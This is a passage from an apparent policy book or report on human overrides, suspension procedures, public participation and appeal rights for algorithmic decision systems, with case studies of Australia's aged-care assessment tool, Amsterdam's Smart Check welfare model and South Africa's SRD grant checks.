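The software is the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Most of the funding comes from a federal programme, Support at Home, which has eight levels worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* estimates that a one-level error gives a person roughly A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year too much or too little. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

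The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based. *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, explains that the algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well her needs are already being met. The third adds "compounding factors" that make her case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help. It consists of regression equations, statistical formulas that give each factor a weight. The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the first two layers but not the equations, so even an assessor who knows the Rules thoroughly may be unable to work out why a client was placed at level 3.

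The department tried out the tool for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the data. They mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification system that ran alongside human funding decisions, and did not examine the model the department was building. Taylor Fry thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before it affected anyone's funding. They wrote that it was "out of scope" to judge whether the system would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

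Taylor Fry also found that assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to, and that the trial did not show how much help people at each level actually need. According to the Hindustan Times article, the best method would have been to follow people over time and see which services led to good results, but the designers relied on experts' estimates of how much support each set of answers called for.

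A Senate inquiry heard that the department decided in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget to remove the assessors' override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. The decision came about a year and a half before the launch, yet early guidance still promised assessors an override. On 31 October 2025, the day before the new Aged Care Act took effect, the department told assessment organisations that staff should not use the override function to change a client's ongoing home-support classification, for example from level 3 to level 4. They could still use it to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care. The software would prompt them for a reason, and the department would monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with its contracted organisations.

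The department's justification was legal. An official called an assessment delegate formally decides each classification, but the Act requires her to follow the Rules, which in the department's view do not let her choose a different level.

### The case for consistency

The department argued that people with similar needs should get similar funding. This is a serious argument. If one assessor is generous and another strict, an applicant's care depends on who happens to visit her. Overrides could also favour families who argue well, or bring in selective adherence. And when money is limited, raising one person's level can make someone else wait longer. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. (Money may not have been the main constraint, since an independent-minded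 MP told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion, and the minister blamed a shortage of capacity among providers.)

But the software guarantees only that the same entries produce the same level. Two assessors may record different answers for the same person, and each of the 11 clinical tests the tool draws on has its own error rate. The tool can also be consistently wrong about people whose condition its questions capture badly. In June 2026, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because the IAT had repeatedly rated their need for help as less urgent than it was.

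A ban on overrides may also lead assessors to adjust their answers until the software produces the level they think is right. This has the same effect as an override, but it leaves no record of the disagreement and corrupts the data the department would need to improve the algorithm.

### Complaints, reviews and two inquiries

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that there have been 989 requests for review of the IAT's decisions since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Opposition MP David Batt's page *Aged care assessments from humans not AI* puts the 989 requests in the first five months, which would make the monthly rate about fourteen times that of 2024–25.

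By early June 2026, the department had finalised 606 of the requests. It affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 unexplained. Of the 224 decisions it affirmed or changed, the department changed 59%. That share isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, and many people with wrong classifications never ask. A review may also change a result because the assessor entered something incorrectly, which is weak evidence about the algorithm.

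The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in April 2026 and reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department had defended the tool by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments completed in 2024–25, which informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. He also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This complicates the argument for override, because the people given that power may not all be qualified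 to use it.

Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are defensible. The equations may be simple enough for an expert to check, but few people outside the department had seen them. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce results.

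Anderson's investigation supports a finding about poor administration much better than one about the algorithm's accuracy. Orange City Life reports him as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate, but he did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received a wrong one. One complaint he received, described by SocialMag, came from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The case shows how a disputed priority can affect one person, but not how common such cases are.

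He recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when an outcome is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also promised an independent review of both algorithms, with a report in the first half of 2027.

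The opposition senator Anne Ruston had already introduced a bill to let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's output. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 the right to a reassessment if they believe the result was wrong. An online petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it in the lower house.

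In November 2026, a Senate committee also called for a change in the law, in an interim report with 19 recommendations. According to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*, the committee wanted people to be able to intervene at the point of assessment, and criticised the government's new mechanism for people with complex needs as too inflexible at that stage. Timing matters most for people who are deteriorating quickly, because a correction made after months of review may no longer match their needs.

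The department removed the assessors' judgement without good public evidence that the software did better alone. Its critics want to restore that judgement but have not shown that assessors would correct more errors than they caused.

### When overrides reduce errors

Suppose the software is wrong in 120 of 1,000 cases, and assessors override 150 outputs. The number of errors afterwards is

errors before − errors corrected + correct outputs spoiled

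If 90 of the overrides correct an error and 60 replace a correct output with a wrong one, errors fall from 120 to 90 (120 − 90 + 60). If only 50 correct an error and 100 replace a correct output with a wrong one, errors rise to 170, although the override rate is still 15%.

With eight funding levels, an assessor can also rightly reject a level but pick another wrong one. The number of errors stays the same, but the person being assessed may be better off if she is now one level short instead of three.

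Errors also differ in size. Suppose that in the worse case the 50 corrections each restore A$20,000 of care to someone with severe needs, while the 100 mistakes each add A$5,300 of care that the person doesn't need. Errors have risen by 50, but misplaced money has fallen by A$470,000. Whoever grants the power to override therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, as a hospital does when it sets a cut-off.

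An assessor sitting in someone's living room will find it easier to raise that person's level than to lower it. The agency should count increases and reductions separately, because overrides that only raise levels add to its costs or to other people's waiting times.

People also differ in how well they use this power. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and were more likely to use relevant information that it lacked and less likely to overreact to striking events. Bail differs from home care, where the assessor has met the client and asked her dozens of questions, but the result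 is a good reason to measure overrides by person as well as in total.

### Measuring overrides when nobody knows the right answer

A hospital eventually learns which patients deteriorated, but a home-care agency has no such event to check against because nobody can observe how much help a person really needed. The agency can still get a reasonable estimate by asking a panel.

The agency takes a random sample of overridden cases and gives each to two experienced assessors from another district, who review the client's records without seeing the software's level or the override. Each chooses a level, and a third assessor settles any disagreement. These reviewers should also speak to the client, since the original assessor may have overridden the output because of something missing from the records. The agency has to publish how often the first two reviewers agree, because if they often differ,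 small differences between the software and the agency's assessors mean little.

The agency can learn whether overrides help by examining only the overridden cases, because these include every output that an override corrected or made wrong. It can estimate how many errors were missed by checking a sample of the accepted outputs.

In the first example, there were 150 overrides and 850 accepted outputs. Suppose the panel reviews 75 of the overrides and 85 of the accepted outputs. It sides with the assessor in 45 of the 75 overrides and with the software in the other 30, which scales up to 90 corrections and 60 spoiled outputs. It also finds 3 errors among the 85 accepted outputs, which scales up to 30. Adding these to the 60 spoiled outputs gives an estimated total of 90 errors. But the sample is small. The true share of good overrides could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 70%, so the panel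 can't quite rule out that overriding makes no difference. A larger sample would settle this, and an agency that handles thousands of overrides could easily collect one.

Later events, such as falls and early moves into residential care, provide a second check, but they are easy to misread. If an assessor raises a client's level and the client stays well, the extra help may be the reason, so her good health doesn't prove the override was unnecessary. The bail researchers faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. They addressed it partly by using the fact that the courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random. An agency could get similar evidence by introducing override in randomly chosen districts first and comparing clients' outcomes there with those elsewhere.

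A country that forbids overrides can collect evidence too. Its assessors could record the level they would choose before the software shows its own, without changing anyone's funding, and a panel could review a sample of the disagreements. Recording the level would take an assessor a minute or two per case. If Australia had done this from November 2025, the Senate committee would have had figures on the ban's harms and benefits.

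### Five ways to arrange overrides

| Arrangement | Who settles a disagreement | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free override | The person handling the case | Urgent decisions, where waiting does more harm than a mistake | Nobody learns why staff depart from outputs |
| Override with reasons | The same person, who records why | Frequent decisions that are easy to reverse | Paperwork discourages good overrides, or the reasons become a formality |
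| Second approval | A colleague who can refuse | Expensive decisions, or ones that are hard to reverse | Delay, and an approver who may know the case less well |
| Escalation | A specialist team or a senior office | Rare cases that the rules did not foresee | The wrong output may stand while the case waits |
| No override | Nobody; only new entries or new rules change the result | Calculations from agreed facts | A flaw in the rules reaches everyone it affects |

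Nurses at the bedside should be able to override the system without prior approval. A nurse should always be able to visit a patient whom the software has not flagged, and to refuse to start a treatment that she believes will harm her patient. She can write down her reasons afterwards. If she needs a physician's approval first, as Melissa Beebe did to override a sepsis alert, she cannot act when no physician answers the phone.

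Requiring a second person to approve an override works better when the decision can wait a day. Allegheny County's call screeners needed such approval for some overrides and still overrode wrong scores, so the requirement doesn't necessarily prevent good overrides. It may also prevent some bad ones if the approver reviews the evidence before signing.

How well escalation works depends on how quickly the office at the top responds. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's earlier report on visa decisions, *What if the computer is wrong*, advised agencies to be prepared to check an automated output whenever there is a serious question about it. That is a sensible test for accepting a case, but the rules also need a deadline for the response and an interim decision. For example, the client might receive the level the assessor proposed until the specialist team replies, and the agency would not reclaim the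 difference if the team disagreed.

It is reasonable to have no override for a calculation such as an annual increase in line with inflation. If the result is wrong, someone has entered a wrong figure or written a wrong formula, and correcting that is better than letting each official choose a different amount. Assessing how much help a person needs is different, because two people who give identical answers may still need different amounts.

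For a programme like Australia's, the best starting point is probably override with reasons combined with second approval. The assessor would propose a different level and explain why, and the delegate would accept or refuse it within a few days. Australia already has both roles and mainly lacks the legal power. If assessors disputed 15% of some 200,000 assessments a year, as in the example, delegates would have 30,000 proposals to consider. At an hour each, this would need fewer than twenty full-time staff nationwide.

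This arrangement can also help the government make decisions more consistent. If forty assessors write that the tool underrates people with a particular disease, the department can change the rule for everyone, and assessors no longer need to override it. Under the present ban, the department has to learn about the problem from complaints. The department would need to publish the common reasons for overrides and check whether some districts or groups of clients receive far more of them than others with similar needs.

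### When to suspend the whole system

Overrides correct one case at a time, so when a fault affects every case, someone has to be able to stop the system.

In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI took the first version of Epic's sepsis model out of use. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Covid-19 pandemic had changed the hospital's patients and led the model to produce spurious alerts, because a fever no longer pointed to bacterial sepsis as it had before. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) found that daily alerts across the hospitals studied rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

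Nobody had changed the software, so a rule to retest it after every update would not have caught this fault. A daily count of alerts per patient would have. The invented hospital with the deterioration alert could therefore agree on several triggers in advance:

| Trigger | First response | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory feed fails for more than an hour | Stop the scores that depend on it | The software does so automatically and tells the wards |
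| Alerts per patient rise by half within a week | Stop alerts to nurses' phones; a response nurse checks the list | Senior doctor on duty |
| Nurses have to review more than six alerts an hour for two shifts | Add staff, or suspend alerts on the affected wards | Senior doctor on duty |
| A patient suffers serious harm and the output may have contributed | Suspend wherever the same fault could recur | Senior doctor on duty |
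| The vendor changes the model without notice | Return to the old version, or suspend | Critical-care lead |

The limit of six an hour comes from the hospital's simulated shift.

Agencies also need a trigger for suspending a system when the law changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* found that from April 2022 to July 2024, an Australian welfare system automatically cancelled job seekers' payments without the oversight that an amended law required. The software had not been updated to reflect the amendment. An agency can guard against this by having its lawyers certify the system before a new law takes effect, and suspending the affected function on that date if they haven't.

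### Who may stop it, and what replaces it

Stopping a system should be easy, so the hospital's role map lets the senior doctor on duty suspend the system alone at any hour. Any nurse can ask for a suspension, and the doctor should record both refusals and approvals. In the city's home-care assessment, errors build up over weeks, so the decision can wait for the director of social services. The director's deputy needs the same power because a fault may appear during a holiday.

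Suspending the alert also harms patients. If the hospital's 10,000 patients are a year's admissions, the alert flags about eight deteriorating patients a week. In the simulated shifts, nurses working without the system noticed half of the deteriorating patients they were tested on, so a week without the alert might leave four patients without an early response. The senior doctor has to weigh this against the harm from the fault, and can often reduce both harms by suspending the alert only on a few wards or for one group of patients.

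The wards also need a replacement they can use immediately when the alert is suspended. NHS hospitals can use the National Early Warning Score, which nurses calculate from observations such as pulse and breathing rate. The hospital has to keep charts on the wards, schedule extra rounds and practise the switch once a year. If it has cut nursing posts because the alert saves time, it won't have enough nurses to use the replacement.

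Switching off the software used to award a public benefit could leave people with nothing if there is no fallback. About 113,150 Australians were waiting for an aged-care assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospital, so making new applicants wait for a repair would be a poor fallback. The city could plan to continue existing awards, postpone all reductions and let care assessors set interim hours for new applicants with a senior assessor's approval.

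Some agencies stop only the most harmful function. In the Australian welfare case, the government paused some cancellations, but the rest of the compliance system kept running and thousands of people still had payments suspended every quarter, according to BSL's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings*. Stopping only one function is sensible if the fault is confined to it, but someone should have to show that it is. The same wrong record can lead to a suspended payment as easily as to a cancelled one.

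### Who may restart it

Restarting the system should require more evidence than stopping it, and should involve more than one person. The vendor or the IT team can report that it has fixed the fault, but both have reasons to want the system running again. In the hospital, the clinical safety officer would check the repair and the medical director would decide whether to restart. The critical-care lead would first run the alert silently on current patients and compare its scores with their outcomes. The test should include the cases that went wrong and a sample that the fault did not affect, since a repair can cause new errors.

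Before the restart, someone also has to find the people the faulty system has already affected. The hospital would look for patients still on the wards whose scores were falsely reassuring. The city would recalculate every award made since the fault began and pay any shortfall without waiting for residents to complain. It can do this only if its records show which version of the rules produced each result.

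Each suspension needs a review date, perhaps after two weeks. Otherwise a temporary stop can last for a year without anyone deciding to withdraw the system, while the wards rely on extra rounds that nobody has funded.

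## Giving affected people a say and a way to challenge

A city can recalculate awards after a fault only if someone tells it about the fault, and the first person to notice is often the one whose money or help has stopped. Some of these people could also have warned the city before the system went live. An institution needs to consult people before launch and give them a way to report and challenge errors afterwards. If someone mistypes a resident's answers in a home-care assessment, she needs an appeals office that can correct them, even if a panel helped choose the questions. But that office can't consider whether the city should have bought the software.

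### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model is one of the best-documented cases of people trying to influence a system before deployment. When someone in the city applies for welfare, a caseworker checks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators, who may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from a city adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a learned model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people in debt collection.

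The developers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Their model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as past benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and this training data had two problems. First, staff had decided which cases were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was subjective. Second, more than half of the cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, found this mismatch when the city gave it the code and ran tests on its behalf.

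Whether the model was fair depended on the measure. These are the results for the original version:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

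The model looks worse for Dutch applicants on the second row and worse for non-Dutch applicants on the others. No adjustment could have made all four rows equal. The last two rows count the same wrong flags but divide them by different numbers, and the figures imply that about 53% of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, compared with 40% of non-Dutch applicants. (Those shares come from staff's own labels, so they may reflect past bias.)

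The city chose to equalise the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This is a reasonable aim, but an applicant might object that an honest non-Dutch applicant would still be more likely to face an investigation than an honest Dutch one. If the model wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, it would flag about 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 35% of the non-Dutch ones. Data scientists can calculate these figures, but they have no special claim to decide which row to equalise.

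### The objections and the pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent them, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. After its comments, the city reduced the number of variables and removed those that might introduce bias, such as age. Two further meetings failed to persuade the members, and after six months they stopped taking part. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate.

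The city went ahead and ran the model on recent applications in May 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, without any consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that, unlike the model, they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

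The developers then reweighted the past cases. Among those worth investigating, they gave more weight to cases involving people with Western nationalities and less to those involving people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the remaining cases. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but the model became less fair to full-time parents. In the Dutch public register of algorithms, the City of Amsterdam claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate.

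Neither claim held up in the live pilot. From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Investigations went up, while the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which the city could easily have corrected, but has no simple explanation for the reversed bias. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

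The Participation Council's members objected to subjecting every applicant to this kind of screening because of a small number of frauds. They would presumably have objected to an accurate model too, so the pilot's poor results did not prove them right, and no bias test could have settled the matter. Their 3% was also not quite the right comparison, because Smart Check looked for mistakes as well as fraud. The city deserves credit for testing its model, opening it to outsiders and stopping when the results were poor. But it stopped for its own reasons, and no one who had to answer the members' main objection ever ruled on it.

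### Whether a say without a vote is enough

The classic criticism of such arrangements is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) by the American planner Sherry Arnstein. She counted consultation as a form of tokenism when it lets people speak without assuring them that anyone will act on what they say. The Participation Council did somewhat better, since its comments changed the model's inputs, but it had no power over whether the project continued.

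Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group. Emotion is a poor reason to discount the council's view, because the childcare benefits scandal had recently shown what a wrong accusation can do to a family. A better argument against giving such a body a veto is that fifteen people can't easily speak for the roughly 35,000 Amsterdammers who receive welfare, let alone for people who have yet to apply. Some women might also have preferred a well-tested model to caseworkers who wrongly flagged women more often than men. Members also need technical help, because without their own statistician they would have had trouble seeing what the choice between the third and fourth rows of the table meant for an honest applicant.

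A limited decision right would address much of both arguments. The representatives could have the right to refer a disputed system to the elected city council, which would have to vote in public and answer their objections in writing. They would also need a budget for an independent adviser, access to test results, and a say in which fairness measure the city uses and what test result would end the project. The final decision would stay with officials whom voters can remove, but staff could no longer treat the objection as just another comment and proceed.

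Citizens' juries address mandate differently, by recruiting a cross-section of the public and giving them time to learn. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) describes two British juries of 18 people that each met for five days. Jurors compared three systems, and the more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its results. They voted for one system in each of four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding whether someone accused of a minor offence should go on a rehabilitation programme instead of facing a charge.

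In the two health cases, jurors favoured accuracy over explanation, which should caution professionals who assume that patients want explanations above all. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors valued explanation as much as accuracy or more. They reasoned that an explanation helps a rejected candidate or an offender do better next time, and helps people find and correct bias.

Still, the 36 jurors made hypothetical choices, and the exercise assumed that accuracy was known and that more explanation meant less accuracy. Smart Check was easy to inspect and still performed badly. Jurors are also not the people affected. Someone who would accept an unexplained stroke diagnosis might not accept an unexplained refusal of treatment.

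A hospital can ask members of its patient panel how many false alarms from the deterioration alert they would accept to find one more deteriorating patient, which is more specific than asking whether they trust AI. The panel could look at the number of missed patients and false alarms at each cut-off, then hear from a ward nurse, a patient kept awake by false alarms and a relative of someone the ward reached too late. Each member would write down an answer privately before and after the discussion. The critical-care lead should receive all the answers as well as the average, because an average of eleven could hide a split between members who would accept three false alarms and members who would accept twenty.

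### What a person needs to challenge a result

Suppose the invented city's software reduces a resident's home care from fourteen hours a week to nine, and she thinks it is wrong.

| Step | What she should receive | What is likely to happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter before the reduction, explaining that software calculated it | She doesn't know that there is a calculation to dispute |
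| Reasons | The answers that put her in band four, and the change that would have put her in band five | She can say only that the result feels wrong |
| Access to data | A copy of her sixty answers and any other records used | A mistyped answer stays on file |
| A reviewer with authority | Someone who can hear new evidence and change the band | The review repeats the calculation |
| Time limits | Enough time to appeal, and a date by which the city must reply | The case drags on while her needs change |
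| Interim relief | Her old hours until the reply | She wins the appeal after a fall at home |

Interim relief is easy to leave out because it costs money even when the agency was right, but the cost is often modest. If 100 residents appeal and each keeps five extra hours a week for three weeks, the city pays for 1,500 hours, some of which it owed anyway. Deciding appeals quickly lowers the cost, which gives the city a reason to meet its own deadline. New applicants have no existing hours to keep, so they need a provisional award.

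A formal complaint about a missed alert can help later patients, but a hospital patient who is getting worse may have only minutes and needs someone to come to the bedside. Under Martha's Rule, which NHS England began introducing in 2024, patients and families who are worried that someone is getting worse can ask for an urgent review by a different clinical team. They can ask even if the software hasn't flagged the patient, so the rule is a good protection when the software fails to raise an alert, provided that staff don't treat a low score as a reason to refuse the review.

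### Rights to information and review

Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has covered several of the steps for significant decisions that software makes alone. Huq lists the safeguards: people must receive information about the decision and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The list doesn't include a deadline for the reply or a pause in the decision while the person waits. Article 22C also doesn't apply once an official is meaningfully involved.

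The EU's Court of Justice has been more specific about the reasons people must be given. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

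The ruling also limits the secrecy defence that SCHUFA had relied on. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically deny access on that ground. This is a sensible compromise, but it depends on a regulator with the time and skill to read the material. A customer refused a cheap phone contract may also not take the case that far. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this one doesn't bind British courts.

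Telling people what would have changed their result is especially helpful when the decision follows fixed rules. A resident who is told "One more point for eating would have put you in band five" knows which answer to check. She still doesn't know whether the boundary is in the right place or whether the sixty questions capture her illness, and to dispute those she would have to challenge the rules.

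Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even when an official takes part in the decision. It gives a person the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a system in one of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, other than critical infrastructure, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must provide the explanation, so a city using the system can't simply refer the person to its software supplier.

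Article 86 also has gaps. It gives a right to an explanation but not to a review, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right. It depends on the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people probably can't make much use of it before those rules apply in December 2027. It doesn't cover a deterioration alert that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. It probably doesn't cover a points program that only adds up answers either, since that may not be AI under the Act. If an assessor also reviews each result, the invented resident might have neither this right nor the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, and would have to rely on ordinary administrative law to get reasons and to appeal.

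### South Africa: challenging a whole system

Individual appeals do little good if the rules prevent the reviewer from finding the error. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, introduced in May 2020, pays R370 (about US$23) a month to some 8 million adults with very little money. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) uses an automated system to check eligibility. The system searches for applicants in government databases, such as those for tax and unemployment insurance, and asks banks how much money reached applicants' accounts that month. Anyone who received more than R624 was ineligible. The bank check ignored the reason for a payment, so a loan or money held for a relative could disqualify an applicant.

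Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal and could do so only online. They could not submit evidence that had been missing from the original application, and the application form had no way to upload extra evidence either. Someone whose account had briefly held a sister's money could therefore appeal but couldn't prove whose money it was.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants went to court in July 2023 to challenge the regulations themselves. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria largely agreed with them. Judge Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and limited "income" to regular money from work, business or investments. He declared both the database checks and the bank check invalid. He also let appellants submit new evidence,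 by deleting "not" from the rule that they "may not" do so. Finally, he found that SASSA's failure to pay successful applicants on time or at all was unlawful. Both sides had accepted that 10% to 15% of them went unpaid each month.

The evidence that the checks wrongly excluded people is stronger than the evidence of how many. The applicants cited a 2021 report which used labour-market turnover, not a count of cases, to estimate that the system falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people because its unemployment data were one to two years old. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley, in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), attributes the fall to the new digital process, but the government lowered the income limit from R595 to R350 at the same time. These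 totals don't show how much of the fall was due to automation.

Twala accepted that a programme of this size needs protection against fraud, and he allowed SASSA to keep asking people who apply for the grant about all the money they receive. His order is weakest on what should replace the checks he struck out. For the bank check, the applicants in the case had proposed a narrower order, under which SASSA would report to the court within six months on how it was repairing the fault and disregard the check's results until the court was satisfied. That would have allowed a check that could tell a loan from a wage.

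The High Court gave the government permission to appeal in March 2025, as allAfrica reported, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, the state's lawyers said that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing automation with human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". They argued that people wrongly excluded because of old data could appeal and have the data corrected. The Treasury estimated that what the applicants wanted would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose.

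Scale is a strong argument against having officials decide every application by hand, but a much weaker one against having them hear appeals or help the minority who can't apply online. The promise that appeals would correct mistakes is hard to reconcile with a rule that excluded new evidence, and the government had already conceded in the High Court that the process was too narrow. On the point about money, the applicants' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, replied that a government that wants fewer recipients should openly change the criteria. He is right even if the Treasury's figures are accurate, because if inaccurate checks keep spending down, nobody has to defend the number of eligible people who go without.

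Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November 2026. An appeal in South Africa normally suspends the order under challenge. Campaigners quoted in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026) said more than 16 million poor adults were in limbo. Unlike an individual appeal, a case of this kind can change the rules for everyone, but this one has taken more than three years, and people who missed a month's grant needed the money that month.

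### Why few complaints do not mean few errors

Suppose the invented city reassesses 2,000 residents and gives 200 of them too few hours. Perhaps 120 of those suspect a mistake, 60 of them know how to appeal, and 20 do so. The appeal rate is only 1%, although the city got one case in ten wrong. If the city prints the appeal form on the back of next year's letter, appeals may triple even if it makes no more errors. A manager who treats a low number of complaints as success therefore has a reason to leave the form off.

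Some affected people are also less likely to complain than others. Residents who receive too many hours seldom object, and a patient the alert missed may not know it existed. People who never get into the system have no rejection to appeal, and the South African campaigners say online-only access shuts out roughly 14% of eligible people.

The share of appeals that succeed is no better as a measure of error. According to Roberts (2026), the applicants in the South African case told the appeal court that 99% of appeals failed, and they called such figures a "massive red flag". If that rate is accurate, nearly every rejection may have been correct, or reviewers may have used the same stale data and reached the same result. A high success rate, like the one in Australia's aged-care reviews, is also ambiguous because people with strong cases are more likely to request a review.

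Complaints can show where to look for problems, if they reach the person who can change something. The complaints officer should record the output, the cut-off in force, the software version and the apparent cause of each problem. The officer can send a mistyped answer back to the assessor, but should send a group of complaints about the boundary between bands four and five to the council's care committee, which set that boundary.

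The committee shouldn't move the boundary because of complaints alone. People just below a boundary have the most to gain from one more point, so they will complain more than others even if the boundary is in the right place. Assessors could revisit 100 randomly chosen residents just below it who did not complain. If 25 of them need the hours that band five provides, the committee has a rough estimate of the harm and a reason to act that doesn't depend on who was well enough to complain. It should then publish its decision and reasons, and the complaints officer should tell the people who complained.

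In the hospital, the head of patient experience would send this information to the critical-care lead. The most important complaints may not mention software. A daughter who writes that nobody came when she said her mother was getting worse probably doesn't know a score existed, so the complaints officer has to look it up. If the score was just under the cut-off, the critical-care lead should see the letter.

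## Having auditors and regulators check the arrangement

A complaints officer can send a daughter's letter to the critical-care lead, but can't make the lead act on it. Someone outside that chain has to check whether the people named in the role map carry out the roles it assigns them. Several kinds of auditor and regulator do this, with very different powers.

### What each checker can see, demand and order

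Powers vary between countries, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Checker | Can see | Can demand | Can order |
|---|---|---|---|
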